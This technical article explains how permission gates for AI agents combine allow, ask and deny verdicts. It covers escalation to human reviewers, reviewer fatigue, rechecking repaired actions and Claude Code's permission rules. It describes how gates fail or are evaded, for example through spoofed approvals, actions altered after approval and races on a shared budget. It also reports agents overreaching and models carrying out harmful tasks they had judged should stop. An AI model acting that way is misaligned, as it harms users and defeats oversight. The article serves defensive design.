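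They report false allows and false reviews, each as a share of all cases. They count a review as false only if the right verdict was allow.

Both rates depend on the mix of cases because they divide by the total number of cases. If 10 of 10,000 emails are harmful and the gate sends every email, its false-allow rate is only 0.1 per cent, even though it blocks none of the harmful ones. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore also report an attack success rate, which counts only attacks that the gate should have denied or escalated.

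VeriWeave gave the correct verdict in 98.9 per cent of the cases and had no false allows. Two simpler gates, which decided by the agent's role or by attributes of the request, were right in 59 and 49 per cent respectively. The comparison favours VeriWeave because many cases depended on missing documents or mandatory reviews, which the simpler gates could not represent.

The researchers then removed one control at a time:

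| Control removed | Correct verdicts | False-allow rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.88% | 0% | 0% |
| Required evidence | 71.27% | 28.73% | 57.15% |
| Deny overrides other verdicts | 76.75% | 21.15% | 0% |
| Review of actions that match no rule | 86.04% | 12.84% | 14.27% |
| Mandatory human review | 89.98% | 8.90% | 0% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 91.55% | 6.65% | 0% |
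| Check for contradictory evidence | 98.80% | 0.08% | 0.67% |

Without the rule that a deny overrides other verdicts, the gate wrongly allowed more than a fifth of all cases. Yet none of the attacks succeeded, apparently because none exploited conflicting rules. A company that looked only at the attack success rate might conclude that it doesn't need this rule.

Removing a control matters only in the cases that need it, so the rates largely reflect how many such cases the researchers generated, and the order of the rows isn't a general ranking of the controls. Removing "deny dominates" would do less harm at a company whose rules rarely conflict, and removing the last control would do more harm at one with many contradictory documents.

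The table also suggests that VeriWeave's remaining errors came from its evidence requirement, which probably rejected good documents. The complete gate got 1.12 per cent of cases wrong, but never by allowing something it shouldn't. When the researchers removed the evidence requirement, correct verdicts and false allows added up to 100 per cent, so every remaining error was a false allow.

The software also gave the expected result in 12 end-to-end scenarios and answered 40,040 requests without a failure. With 32 requests at a time, 95 per cent of the answers took less than 109 milliseconds.

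### 150 cases with human labels

For another test, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled them independently, without seeing the system's verdicts, and agreed on every case. They would have allowed 80 actions, reviewed 20 and denied 50.

VeriWeave agreed with them on 120 cases. All 30 of its errors were needless reviews, so it escalated 37.5 per cent of the actions it should have allowed. Cedar and another policy engine, Open Policy Agent, scored the same when they ran versions of the same policies, so the problem seems to lie in the policies and not in the software.

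Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, got 146 of the 150 actions right, with no false allows. It escalated one action it should have allowed and three it should have denied. The paper counts all four as false reviews, a rate of 2.67 per cent, but by its own definition only the action that should have been allowed is a false review, so the rate is 0.67 per cent.

This result supports using a language model as a judge, since the model avoided 29 of the 30 needless reviews without allowing anything harmful. It is weaker evidence that the model could replace the gate, because only 70 scenarios called for a review or a denial. A judge that wrongly allowed 4 per cent of such actions would still have about a 6 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 70. The researchers also didn't run Gemma on the synthetic cases that included attacks. A company could use the model to find rules that cause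 needless reviews, then have a person decide whether to relax them.

### Labels made from the gate's own rules

VeriWeave's accuracy fell from 98.9 per cent on the synthetic cases to 80 per cent on those with human labels, probably mainly because the correct answers for the synthetic cases came from the same evidence and review rules that the gate enforces. A test like this can show whether the software follows its rules. If the rules require a review when a document is missing and the gate allows the action, the test will catch the mistake. It can also show the effect of removing a control or editing a policy. But it can't show whether a missing document should require a review in the first place.

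The developers had also labelled the 150 scenarios. They marked 50 for review, and the human labellers would have allowed 30 of those. VeriWeave apparently escalated the same 30, so by the developers' labels it would have been right every time.

Checking a gate against a second program won't reveal a mistake that both contain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Engines*, compared their gate with a separately written reference program on 72 scenarios. A later review found that both programs still allowed a payment request after someone deleted a required field. The comparison had missed this mistake because none of the 72 scenarios tested it.

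Handschuh and colleagues call such tests "circular evaluation". They recommend choosing the cases and the correct answers before running the system, and using answers that are true by construction. For example, a tester could paste a confidential figure into a public file and see whether the classification check detects it.

Even then, the tester may think only of the tricks that the checks were built to catch. Zabolotnii's correct answers were true by construction, and the final version of the checks stopped every harmful change in the main test. A model from another company, which had not seen the checks, then wrote 79 harmful changes, and the checks let 35 through. Of the 62 that they were meant to catch, they let 16 through.

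### The gate that refuses everything

A gate that refuses every action has no false allows, whatever the test or labels. The table compares three trivial gates with VeriWeave and Gemma on the 150 human-labelled cases.

| Gate | Correct verdicts | False allows | Needless reviews | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalates everything | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
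| Refuses everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| VeriWeave | 120 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the five gates had no false allows, including two that are useless. The role-based gate from the synthetic test also had no false allows here, but it got only 36 cases right, fewer than the gate that refuses everything.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues report needless reviews alongside false allows so that a gate can't score well by sending every case to a person. This penalizes the gate that escalates everything, but the gate that refuses everything still scores perfectly on both measures. Accuracy isn't a reliable way to compare the gates either, because the most dangerous gate in the table gets more cases right than either of these two useless ones.

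To tell these gates apart, a company should report both the share of actions needing denial or review that each gate let through and the share of legitimate actions it allowed at once. Gemma allowed 79 of the 80 legitimate actions at once, VeriWeave allowed 50, and the gates that escalate or refuse everything allowed none.

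## Escalation: who decides, and what the answer covers

Escalating an email only postpones the decision. Someone still has to look at the forecast with the missing label and give an answer, and the gate needs rules for handling that answer, or the lack of one.

### From proposed to permitted or denied

When an agent proposes an action, the gate evaluates it and either permits or denies it. If the verdict is unknown, the gate holds the action until something changes.

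| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The gate starts its checks | Evaluating |
| Evaluating | Every required check allows the action | Permitted |
| Evaluating | A check denies it | Denied |
| Evaluating | No check denies it, but at least one returns unknown | Held |
| Held | An approval or a missing fact arrives | Evaluating |
| Held | The reviewer refuses | Denied |
| Held | The deadline passes | Denied |

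No row goes directly from held to permitted. Fatmi built the Faramesh gate on the same principle. Its verdicts are permit, defer and deny. When someone approves a deferred action, the gate adds the approval to the information it evaluates and runs the whole evaluation again, rather than automatically releasing the action. Suppose a clerk labels the forecast public, but the agent has sent its twentieth email of the day in the meantime. The second evaluation includes both the new label and the updated email count, so the gate denies the action.

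This works only if the rules take the approval into account. If the classification check accepts labels only from the classification service, the clerk's answer changes nothing and the email goes back on hold. The check needs a rule such as "use the service's label or, if there is none, a label from the records team".

An evaluation should end in held if more evidence could change the result, and in denied if it could not. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) distinguishes missing proof from bad proof. If an agent takes a payment amount from an invoice that nobody has validated, the amount may well be right, so the system escalates. If a signature is invalid or an agent exceeds the authority it received, the system denies the action. In tests, it escalated all 200 tasks with an unvalidated value and completed 300 others that came with a signed validation. Two simpler designs also escalated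 all 200, but they let through 66 and 84 per cent of the test attacks, partly because later components could alter an action the gate had approved. The tasks were synthetic and involved no language model, so the results don't show how often a real office would need to escalate.

Some held actions can be resolved without a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) separates escalating to a human from deferring until some condition holds, whereas Faramesh uses "defer" for both. With separate verdicts, the gate can retry a crashed service before it asks a clerk.

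An agent that gets no answer may also ask again. In Faramesh, identical requests wait for the same answer, so a retry doesn't send the reviewer a second question. In one test, 500 simultaneous requests for a single deferred action all received the same decision. Fatmi simulated the approvals, with typical delays of about 50 milliseconds, so the tests show that the software works but not how reviewers would behave.

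### Who may answer, and what they need to see

The right person to ask depends on what is missing. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a user who tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus". Only the user can say which Sarah they meant, how much she should get and why. In the email example, the employee who told the agent to send the forecast can say which quarter they meant. But whoever is responsible for the file should decide whether it is confidential, partly because the employee wants the email to go out. An administrator should resolve gaps and conflicts in the rules. A second model can also answer some questions.

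Tallam's architecture lets authority shrink as it passes from one party to the next, but never grow. Applied to reviews, this means people can't approve actions they have no right to take themselves. If a clerk may not send confidential files, the clerk's approval shouldn't let an agent send them either.

The agent can't answer its own escalation, and text it reads doesn't count as an answer, even an email containing the words "the finance director has approved this". The gate has to collect answers through a channel that the model can't write to. Zheng and Yang also suggest that an escalation can require the user to log in again.

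The request should describe the action's effect in terms the reviewer can judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. For the forecast, a useful request shows the recipient's full address, the file, and the reason for the hold (the classification service returned no label). It should also show the other checks' verdicts, or the clerk may waste time on the address, which the gate has already checked.

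The approval should then apply only to that email. Zheng and Yang tie it to a digest, a short code that software computes from the full contents of the action. If somebody swaps the attachment, the code changes and the approval no longer applies.

### When nobody answers

Reviewers go home, fall ill and overlook messages, so every hold needs a deadline, and silence must not count as consent. Otherwise, an attacker could time a request for two in the morning or hide it among hundreds of others, and the gate would become less strict as its reviewers fell behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

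Holding the email indefinitely isn't safe either. A clerk who clears the backlog in March might approve sending January's forecast to an auditor who no longer works for the company. A deadline prevents this if the action is denied when time runs out. Faramesh allows a time limit to end a deferral, and it denies by default whenever a time-out prevents a decision. Fatmi's guarantee that every action receives a decision doesn't prevent a late approval, because "defer" counts as a decision.

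The refusal should record that nobody answered, because nobody has judged the email to be wrong. The employee can then resubmit it or phone the clerk.

Some actions, such as the call to the fire service described earlier, are more harmful to skip than to take. The company should decide in advance that the gate allows them. Escalating them and treating silence as a yes would delay them, and if nobody replied, they would still go ahead without review.

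### Settling an unknown and lifting a deny

An approver can settle an unknown because the rules left the question open. Reversing a deny means overruling the rules, and a company should grant that power separately, if at all. The "approval gate" in Huang and Zhou's *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies the deny rules first, then the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends only the remaining actions to a person, so a careless approval can't override a deny.

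The case for an emergency override is that rules can't anticipate everything. Suppose the company discovers on a Friday evening that one of its products can catch fire, and wants the agent to email a warning to 300 customers. The sending limit stops the agent after 20 emails. The limit exists to stop a runaway agent, presumably not to block a safety warning, but changing it through the usual process might take until Monday. Without an official way round the limit, somebody may switch off the whole gate, which removes every other check too.

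The case against allowing emergency overrides is that attackers can claim an emergency too, much as the sender of the earlier payment message claimed the CEO's approval. Overrides may also become routine. If an override saves ten minutes, people will be tempted to use it on ordinary days, and the deny rule becomes one more prompt to click through.

Fatmi lists emergency overrides and human approvals as information for the gate to evaluate. On that model, an override should change one rule and let the gate evaluate the action again. For example, a manager could raise the sending limit to 320 until midnight, while the recipient list and the classification check still apply to every warning. An override that simply turned the final deny into an allow would also override every other reason for the deny. The manager might not know about those reasons if the gate stopped at the first deny.

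An override seems worth having for sending limits and similar quotas if someone other than the everyday reviewer controls it, each use expires, and a second person reviews each use afterwards. It probably isn't worth having for confidential files, because nobody can get a file back after it has left the company.

### How well people review

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

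*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts. The study compares this to habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a security warning they have seen many times. The approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 per cent of requests if that share were harmless. But in the study's own survey, fewer than half of respondents (47.7 per cent) believed that they read permission requests carefully. Some users stop reading them altogether and turn on automatic approval, because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Actions ran under automatic approval in 80 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

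An experiment in which the correct decisions are known gives a better idea of accuracy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the tasks. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action.

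| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Time per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% | 40% |
| A model first, then the user | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| The user's standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% | 67% |

Even people who saw every action still approved 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task. With the figures used earlier, a reviewer who missed 40 per cent of harmful emails would be worth consulting only when the chance of harm was below about 4 per cent. Yan's 40 per cent probably overstates how often people would miss real harm, since the accounts were imaginary and some actions were mild. For example, most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. But about a third of the first group also let it read private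 messages.

The standing rules did worst. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance, and participants then approved two-thirds of the overreach when prompted. That rate is partly due to selection, since people who had chosen "never" got no prompt. Selection doesn't explain why the group blocked less overall, but the way participants were assigned might, because Yan put all the later recruits into this group.

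People can also review actively and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents on coding tasks. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors in long records of the agent's steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing an agent's output isn't enough and that people have to supervise it while it works. That supports asking a person before an action runs, but asking first doesn't make the person's answer more accurate.

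*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so these rates may not apply to a company's clerks. The company can measure its clerks' rates by planting harmful requests in the queue and making sure that none can run. If it plants 30 and the clerks catch them all, it can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten.

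### 400 escalations a day

Suppose the gate escalates 400 emails a day and a proper review takes three minutes. That is 20 hours of work a day. A clerk who can review for six hours a day gets through 120 emails, so the company needs four clerks. If it has only one, 280 emails a day reach their deadline and the gate refuses them. If that clerk tries to answer all 400, each email gets 54 seconds.

The first group in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, one clerk would finish the day's queue in under an hour, but the company would have little reason to trust the answers.

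A longer queue can therefore make a gate less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that safety peaks when only some actions are escalated, because tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The company ranks its 400 doubtful emails by risk, has one clerk review the riskiest, and sends the rest unreviewed.

| Emails reviewed | Harmful ones among them | Share the clerk misses | Harmful emails stopped |
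|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 200 | 25 | 20% | 20 |
| 400 | 30 | 50% | 15 |

Reviewing all 400 emails stops fewer harmful ones than reviewing only the riskiest 100. A gate that fails closed would refuse the unreviewed emails instead of sending them. Shortening the queue then could not let more harmful emails through, but it would block more of the company's legitimate mail.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 1,000 tasks a day and three minutes per review, the difference is nearly five hours of reviewing a day.

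### Fewer questions and better ones

Better rules would remove needless reviews from the queue, such as VeriWeave's 30. For the rest, the company can change what it asks reviewers.

Batching combines related requests into one question. If the 400 emails contain only 50 different unlabelled files, labelling each file once takes two and a half hours instead of 20, but each wrong label then affects eight emails on average. Batching makes sense for a fact that the emails share. It is riskier for consent, because a clerk who approves 40 emails with one click may have read only a few of them. Yan's standing rules, which also covered many actions with one answer, did poorly, though they weren't a direct test of batching.

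Another remedy is to ask a narrower question. "Is this the auditor's address?" is easier to answer well than "May the agent continue?" The incident reports and the coding study support this, since users often didn't know what a command would do or which evidence would settle the matter. But clear wording isn't enough. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, and people still approved at least 40 per cent of the overreach.

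It may be better to ask for the missing fact than for consent. People can answer "Send this email?" with a reflexive yes, but not "Which label should this file have?" The rules then use the label to decide whether the email is sent, so a clerk can stop it by choosing "confidential" without refusing a colleague's request. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend this approach for missing details. They keep explicit approval for binding or high-impact steps, and want the policy, not the model, to define which steps those are.

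Zheng and Yang also limit where the new fact can be used. A validated invoice amount can fill only one field of one payment, and only if it is within a set range. They concede that their system will enforce a wrong answer from a trusted source. Likewise, a clerk may choose "public" out of habit. Both teams tested software on simulated tasks, so it is unclear whether tired people supply facts more accurately than they give approvals.

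### A model as first reviewer

A language model doesn't get tired, and it could read all 400 emails before a person sees any. But to save people much work, it must be able to turn an unknown into an allow, whereas the checks described earlier could only make the combined verdict stricter. A model with this power makes permission decisions, so the company has to choose which unknowns it may settle and shouldn't let it override a deny.

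Models also miss harmful actions. *SEAM* (2026) asked models whether to stop or proceed on about 450 harmful computer tasks. Three configurations with extended reasoning approved between 3 and 10 per cent of the tasks, and two without it approved 27 and 38 per cent. When the same models were run as agents on these tasks, they went ahead with 16 to 68 per cent of those they had answered "stop" to as reviewers. A model that recognises harm may therefore cause it anyway, so the reviewer's answer has to go to the gate, which can enforce it.

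Suppose 20 of the 400 emails are harmful and the model approves a tenth of them, or 2. The clerk reviews the other 18 and also misses a tenth, so about 4 harmful emails go out. If the clerk had reviewed all 400 emails with the same accuracy, only 2 would have gone out. The model makes the company safer only if the clerk would miss more than 19 per cent of the harmful emails when reviewing the full queue.

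In Yan's study, the model left people with fewer prompts to answer, but they blocked no more overreach than people who answered all 18.

Yan had a separate model sort software tools by what they can do, and tested asking the user whenever the model wasn't confident. This missed most of the model's mistakes, because they were confident ones. With a rule against one category, the model alone failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools in that category. Sending its low-confidence answers to the user reduced this to 11 per cent, but raised the share of harmless tools stopped or queried from 4 to 7 per cent.

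If the reviewing model fails, its verdict is unknown, as with any other check, and the email should wait for a person. Yan's software handles failed calls and invalid answers this way. If the model normally clears 8 of every 18 emails, as it did with the simulated actions, people review about 220 of the 400, which takes 11 hours. When the model is down, they have to review all 400, which takes 20 hours. A company with just enough clerks for a normal day will have to call in more, or the gate will refuse about 180 emails when their deadlines pass.

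## Actions that change between the verdict and execution

Taking the strictest verdict is safe only if every check evaluates the same action under the same conditions. It can fail if one check alters the action after the others have evaluated it, or if something else changes before the action runs, such as the money left in a budget.

### A corrected price and a spending limit

Some checks repair an action instead of refusing it. In Besanson's purchasing system, a check replaces a faulty price with a stored one. This avoids a review, but the spending-limit check may already have approved the order at the faulty price.

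Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent orders 100 boxes of paper and the company limits each order to $500. The agent's price record says $4 a box. The price check finds that the record is out of date and substitutes the current price of $6. If both checks judge the original order, the limit allows $400, and the company then places an order for $600. An outdated price that is too high causes the opposite mistake:

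| Recorded price | Correct price | Value the limit judged | Value of the corrected order | Checked once | Checked again after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | $400 | $600 | **Placed** | Refused |
| $6 | $4 | $600 | $400 | Refused | Placed |

In the first row, the strictest verdict can't stop the order because no check returned a deny.

Besanson simulated the first mistake with data from an online shop, setting limits between the old and new values of corrected orders. In one run of 10,164 decisions, a gate that checked each order only once, before it was corrected, let through 239 orders that were over the limit. Besanson chose the limits to provoke the mistake, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in a real company. When the gate checked each corrected order again, an audit found no violations in any of 30 runs.

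### Repair, recompute and check again

Besanson's protocol has four steps:

1. **Repair.** Run the check that can repair the action. Here, it changes the price from $4 to $6.
2. **Recompute.** Update everything that depends on the repaired value. The order value rises from $400 to $600.
3. **Check again.** Run every check on the repaired order, including the price check.
4. **Combine.** Take the strictest of the new verdicts. The earlier ones stay in the log but no longer count.

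The spending limit now judges $600 and refuses the order.

The gate could save time by rerunning only the checks that use the changed value. But if the company's list of those checks is incomplete, the original mistake can return, so Besanson recommends rerunning every check when in doubt.

The protocol is meant to guarantee that every check accepts the action that actually runs. This depends on seven assumptions:

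- A check always returns the same verdict for the same action, evidence and state.
- The number of repairs is limited.
- Repairing the price twice has the same effect as repairing it once.
- The replacement price passes the price check.
- The gate recomputes every value that depends on the repair.
- Every relevant check judges the final version.
- Nothing relevant changes between the last check and execution.

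The first assumption is doubtful when the check uses a language model, which may return a different verdict on the same order the second time. The last assumption is hard to meet when several agents share a budget.

Besanson had automated agents review the proof. They accepted it only for the software as written, not for permission gates in general.

### When two checks repair the same order

Now suppose the spending check repairs orders too, by cutting the quantity until the order costs no more than $500. The result depends on which repair comes first:

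| Recorded price | Correct price | Price repaired first | Quantity repaired first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83 boxes for $498 | 100 boxes for $600, refused when checked again |
| $6 | $4 | 100 boxes for $400 | 83 boxes for $332 |

In the first row, the spending check calculates a total of $400 and leaves the quantity alone, but the corrected price then takes the order over the limit. In the second row, the check cuts the order to 83 boxes because the recorded price is too high, and nothing restores the other 17. Running the check again catches the first problem but not the second, because an order of 83 boxes for $332 breaks no rule.

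Besanson compared the two orders of repair on a grid of 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets. The results differed at 86 of them, and at 150 of 200 random points outside the grid. These shares depend on the values chosen for the test, so they don't predict how often real orders would be affected. In one case, the agent's order was for 10 units at a recorded price of 5 and a correct price of 10, with a cost budget of 60 and a carbon budget of 10. Repairing the price first reduced the order to 5 units for 50. The cost budget alone would have allowed 6, so the carbon budget was presumably tighter. Repairing the quantity first left the order at 10 units for 100.

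The order of repairs determines what the company buys, so Besanson treats it as part of the policy. The company should write it down, keep old versions and log which repairs ran. Otherwise, a programmer who swaps two lines of code could change the company's purchasing without anyone deciding to. In this example, it makes sense to repair the price first because the right quantity depends on the price, but not the reverse.

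### A wrong price that the checks accept

Besanson's system makes repairs using the last price that the check accepted. If that price was plausible but wrong, the repair will be wrong too.

Suppose paper costs $6 a box, but one day the supplier's file lists it at $3. The record is recent and complete, so the check accepts it, and the gate stores $3 as the last good price. The next day's record is faulty, so the gate replaces its price with the stored $3. An order for 150 boxes now appears to cost $450 and passes the $500 limit, though it costs $900. Running the checks again doesn't help, because they can't detect that $3 is wrong.

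In a simulation of daily orders, an average of 14.7 repairs per run used a contaminated price. Besanson tested two remedies. Trusting a new price only after three consistent records in a row reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three prices reduced it to 1.8. In a simulation of weekly orders, the average fell from 1.8 to about 0.1 with either remedy. The weekly results still failed the criterion set in advance, which required an improvement in every run, because some runs had no contaminated repairs to begin with.

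Waiting for three consistent records also delays real price changes, and it doesn't help if the supplier repeats the same mistake three times. Still, Besanson is right to separate the decision to use a record for today's order from the decision to store it for later repairs. The same separation applies to an agent's memory, where one false entry can affect many later actions.

When someone discovers a wrong price, the company needs to find the orders that price affected. The log should therefore identify the exact stored entry behind each repair. An early version of Besanson's log identified entries only by product and price, so 3,478 repairs shared 62 identifiers.

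### Approvals that no longer fit the action

An action can also change after someone approves it but before the agent carries it out. Suppose a clerk approves the email to the auditor on Monday, but the agent doesn't send it until Wednesday. By then, another program may have swapped the attachment, or the company may have removed the auditor from the recipient list.

*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes rules for actions that change between the verdict and execution. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is one person's work in progress and has no official standing.

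Under the draft, each approval has a deadline and works only once. As in Faramesh, the gate evaluates an approved action again before it runs, so an emergency stop still blocks it. The approval must be for an "equivalent" action, but the draft doesn't define the word.

Binding the approval to a digest of the action, as described earlier, makes the test exact if the gate recomputes the digest before execution. The digest has to cover every detail that affects the result. If it leaves out the attachment, for example, an attacker can swap the file without changing the digest. The software must also write out the same action the same way each time, or a harmless difference such as the order of the fields will invalidate the approval.

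Saha plans to add a digest to the permit, the token that the gate issues after an allow. The current draft has no digest and relies on the program that executes the action to do what it asked permission to do.

Zheng and Yang's permits do include a digest. Immediately before execution, their software also checks that the permit is current and unused, that the right program is presenting it, that the policy hasn't changed, and that nobody has revoked the underlying authority. These checks are necessary because a digest reveals only changes to the action itself. For example, the email to the auditor has the same digest after the company removes the auditor from the list. Another draft submitted to the IETF warns that matching digests don't prove that a statement about an action is true, or that the action took place.

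A digest can't reveal a change made to the action before the gate computes the digest. Zheng and Yang give the example of an approved payment of 5,000 to a merchant's short name, which another program then converts to a bank account. If that program substitutes an attacker's account and the gate issues the permit afterwards, the digest matches the attacker's payment. To prevent this, they require a signed record from a trusted directory linking the name to the account. In their tests, permits bound to the exact action stopped only about 19 per cent of 2,560 attacks, while the full system stopped them all. But they designed both the system and the attacks, and they run the company behind the software.

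The gate should finish correcting an action before anyone approves it. If a clerk approves 100 boxes at $4 and the gate then corrects the price to $6, the digest changes, so the company needs a new approval. Saha similarly forbids asking people to approve an action whose details already break the rules.

### Two agents and one budget

Suppose several agents share a budget of $1,000 a day and have spent $700. Two of them propose $200 orders at the same moment. The gate reads a balance of $300 for each order and allows both, which brings the day's spending to $1,100. Rechecking each order before execution doesn't prevent this if both rechecks finish before either order reduces the balance.

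Saha's draft requires atomic reservation, which means the gate checks the balance and sets the money aside in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The first order leaves $100, so the gate refuses the second. If an order draws on several budgets, the gate must check all of them before reserving from any, so that a shortfall in one leaves the others untouched. If the company runs several copies of the gate, they must all use the same current balance.

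This can be fast. In the draft's reference implementation, a decision and the report that follows it together took about half a millisecond on one machine.

Reservations could let an agent block everyone else's purchases for the day by obtaining permits for five $200 orders and never placing the orders. The draft therefore recommends a deadline for every permit that reserves money. If no report arrives in time, the gate cancels the permit, logs the cancellation and releases the money.

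Releasing the money is a mistake if the order went through and the software crashed before reporting it. The balance is then $200 too high, and the agents could spend $1,200 in total. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, on bounded capability receipts, counts the money as spent whenever the outcome is unknown and the action may have taken effect. This is safer for a spending limit, though somebody has to correct the balance if the order never went through. The same draft makes an agent fund its helpers' budgets from its own. Otherwise, an agent could copy a $300 allowance to three helpers, and they could spend $900 in total.

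Retrying is also risky when the outcome is unknown. Saha forbids repeating an action unless the software can establish that the first attempt had no effect. If the supplier accepts a reference number with each order, the software can resend the same number so that the supplier recognises the duplicate.

### Three or more repairing checks

Besanson's proof covers a fixed sequence in which each repair runs at most once. With three or more repairing checks, a later repair can make an earlier one necessary again. Suppose the company adds a check that rounds paper orders up to full pallets of 50 boxes. At $6 a box, the spending check cuts the order from 100 boxes to 83, the pallet check raises it back to 100, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

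Besanson leaves open whether, in the general case, the repairs always end, whether different sequences of repairs lead to the same action, and what happens when several agents change shared data at the same time. Mathematicians have studied the first two questions for systems that repeatedly rewrite expressions. If rewriting always stops, and any two sequences that diverge can be brought back together, the final result doesn't depend on the order. The price and quantity repairs fail the second condition.

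A gate can still handle such cases safely by limiting the number of rounds and escalating to a person if the latest version hasn't passed every check unchanged. It may then escalate many ordinary purchases.

If a gate has several checks that can repair an action, it is probably better not to let them change it. The price check can instead refuse the order and report the stored price, and the agent can submit a new order, which goes through every check. This takes another call to the model, but the company no longer has to decide which repair comes first. It still needs to protect its stored prices, because the check could also report a wrong price.

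## How coding agents apply deny, ask and allow rules

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies a version of the strictest-verdict rule on developers' own computers, where it reads files, edits them and runs commands. The program around the model enforces the rules. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts, but Anthropic says they don't change what the program permits. The product changes monthly, so this section describes the behaviour Anthropic documented in November 2026, except where another date appears. The software may behave differently in a test.

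### Deny, then ask, then allow

In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule prompts the user every time, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. The result is the strictest verdict among the matching rules, with "ask" in the place of unknown.

A more specific rule doesn't take priority over a broader one. Suppose a company writes two rules for Amazon's cloud commands, which all begin with `aws`. In these rules, `Bash` is the tool that runs commands, and the asterisk stands for any text.

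- **Deny:** `Bash(aws *)`
- **Allow:** `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which lists stored files

The agent can't list the files, because the deny rule matches that command too. No allow rule can override a deny rule, so the deny list is easy to rely on, but the company can't combine the two to block every `aws` command except one. It could drop the deny rule and keep the allow rule, but then the other `aws` commands would match no rule and usually lead to a prompt. Or it could write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call, to block every `aws` command except the listing.

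File rules do permit limited exceptions. For example, a company can deny `Read(*.env)` and add `Read(!sample.env)` on the next line. The second rule exempts `sample.env`, while the first still blocks all other files ending in `.env`. An exception works only within one source of settings, so a project can't exempt a file that the company's centrally managed settings block.

Rules can come from the company, the user, the project or the command line, and a deny from any of them overrides an allow from any other. If a developer downloads a project that includes its own rules, the deny and ask rules apply immediately, but the allow rules apply only after the developer accepts a dialog that lists them. The project can therefore tighten permissions without the developer's approval but not loosen them, much as ACaM lets a language model raise a security label but not lower it.

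### Every part must be allowed, but one deny is enough

One command line can contain several commands. Claude Code splits it and judges each part. The whole line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands, whereas a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches. Suppose the rules allow `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, deny `git push *`, which uploads code, and don't mention `npm run build`. In the mode that asks about unfamiliar commands, the results are:

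| Command line | First part | Second part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git status && npm test` | Read-only | Allow | Runs |
| `npm test && npm run build` | Allow | No rule | Prompt |
| `npm test && git push` | Allow | Deny | Refused |

Allow and deny rules seem to match differently here, but the result is simply the strictest verdict on any part.

Claude Code treats symbolic links, which are file entries that point to another file, in a similar way. It checks both the path the agent requested and the file the link points to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. For example, if the agent may read the project folder but not the payroll folder, Claude Code refuses to read a payroll file through a link in the project folder. If it can't work out where a link leads, its file tools also refuse access. When a tool opens an approved file, it confirms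 that the path still leads to the same place, in case the path was redirected after the permission check.

Several smaller design choices lean the same way:

- An allow rule for `src/**` covers only the `src` folder in the current directory, while a deny rule with the same pattern covers folders of that name at any depth.
- A deny rule can match a single setting of a tool call. An allow rule can't, because one safe setting doesn't make the whole call safe.
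- If a path pattern is malformed, a deny rule still protects that exact path, while an allow rule approves nothing.

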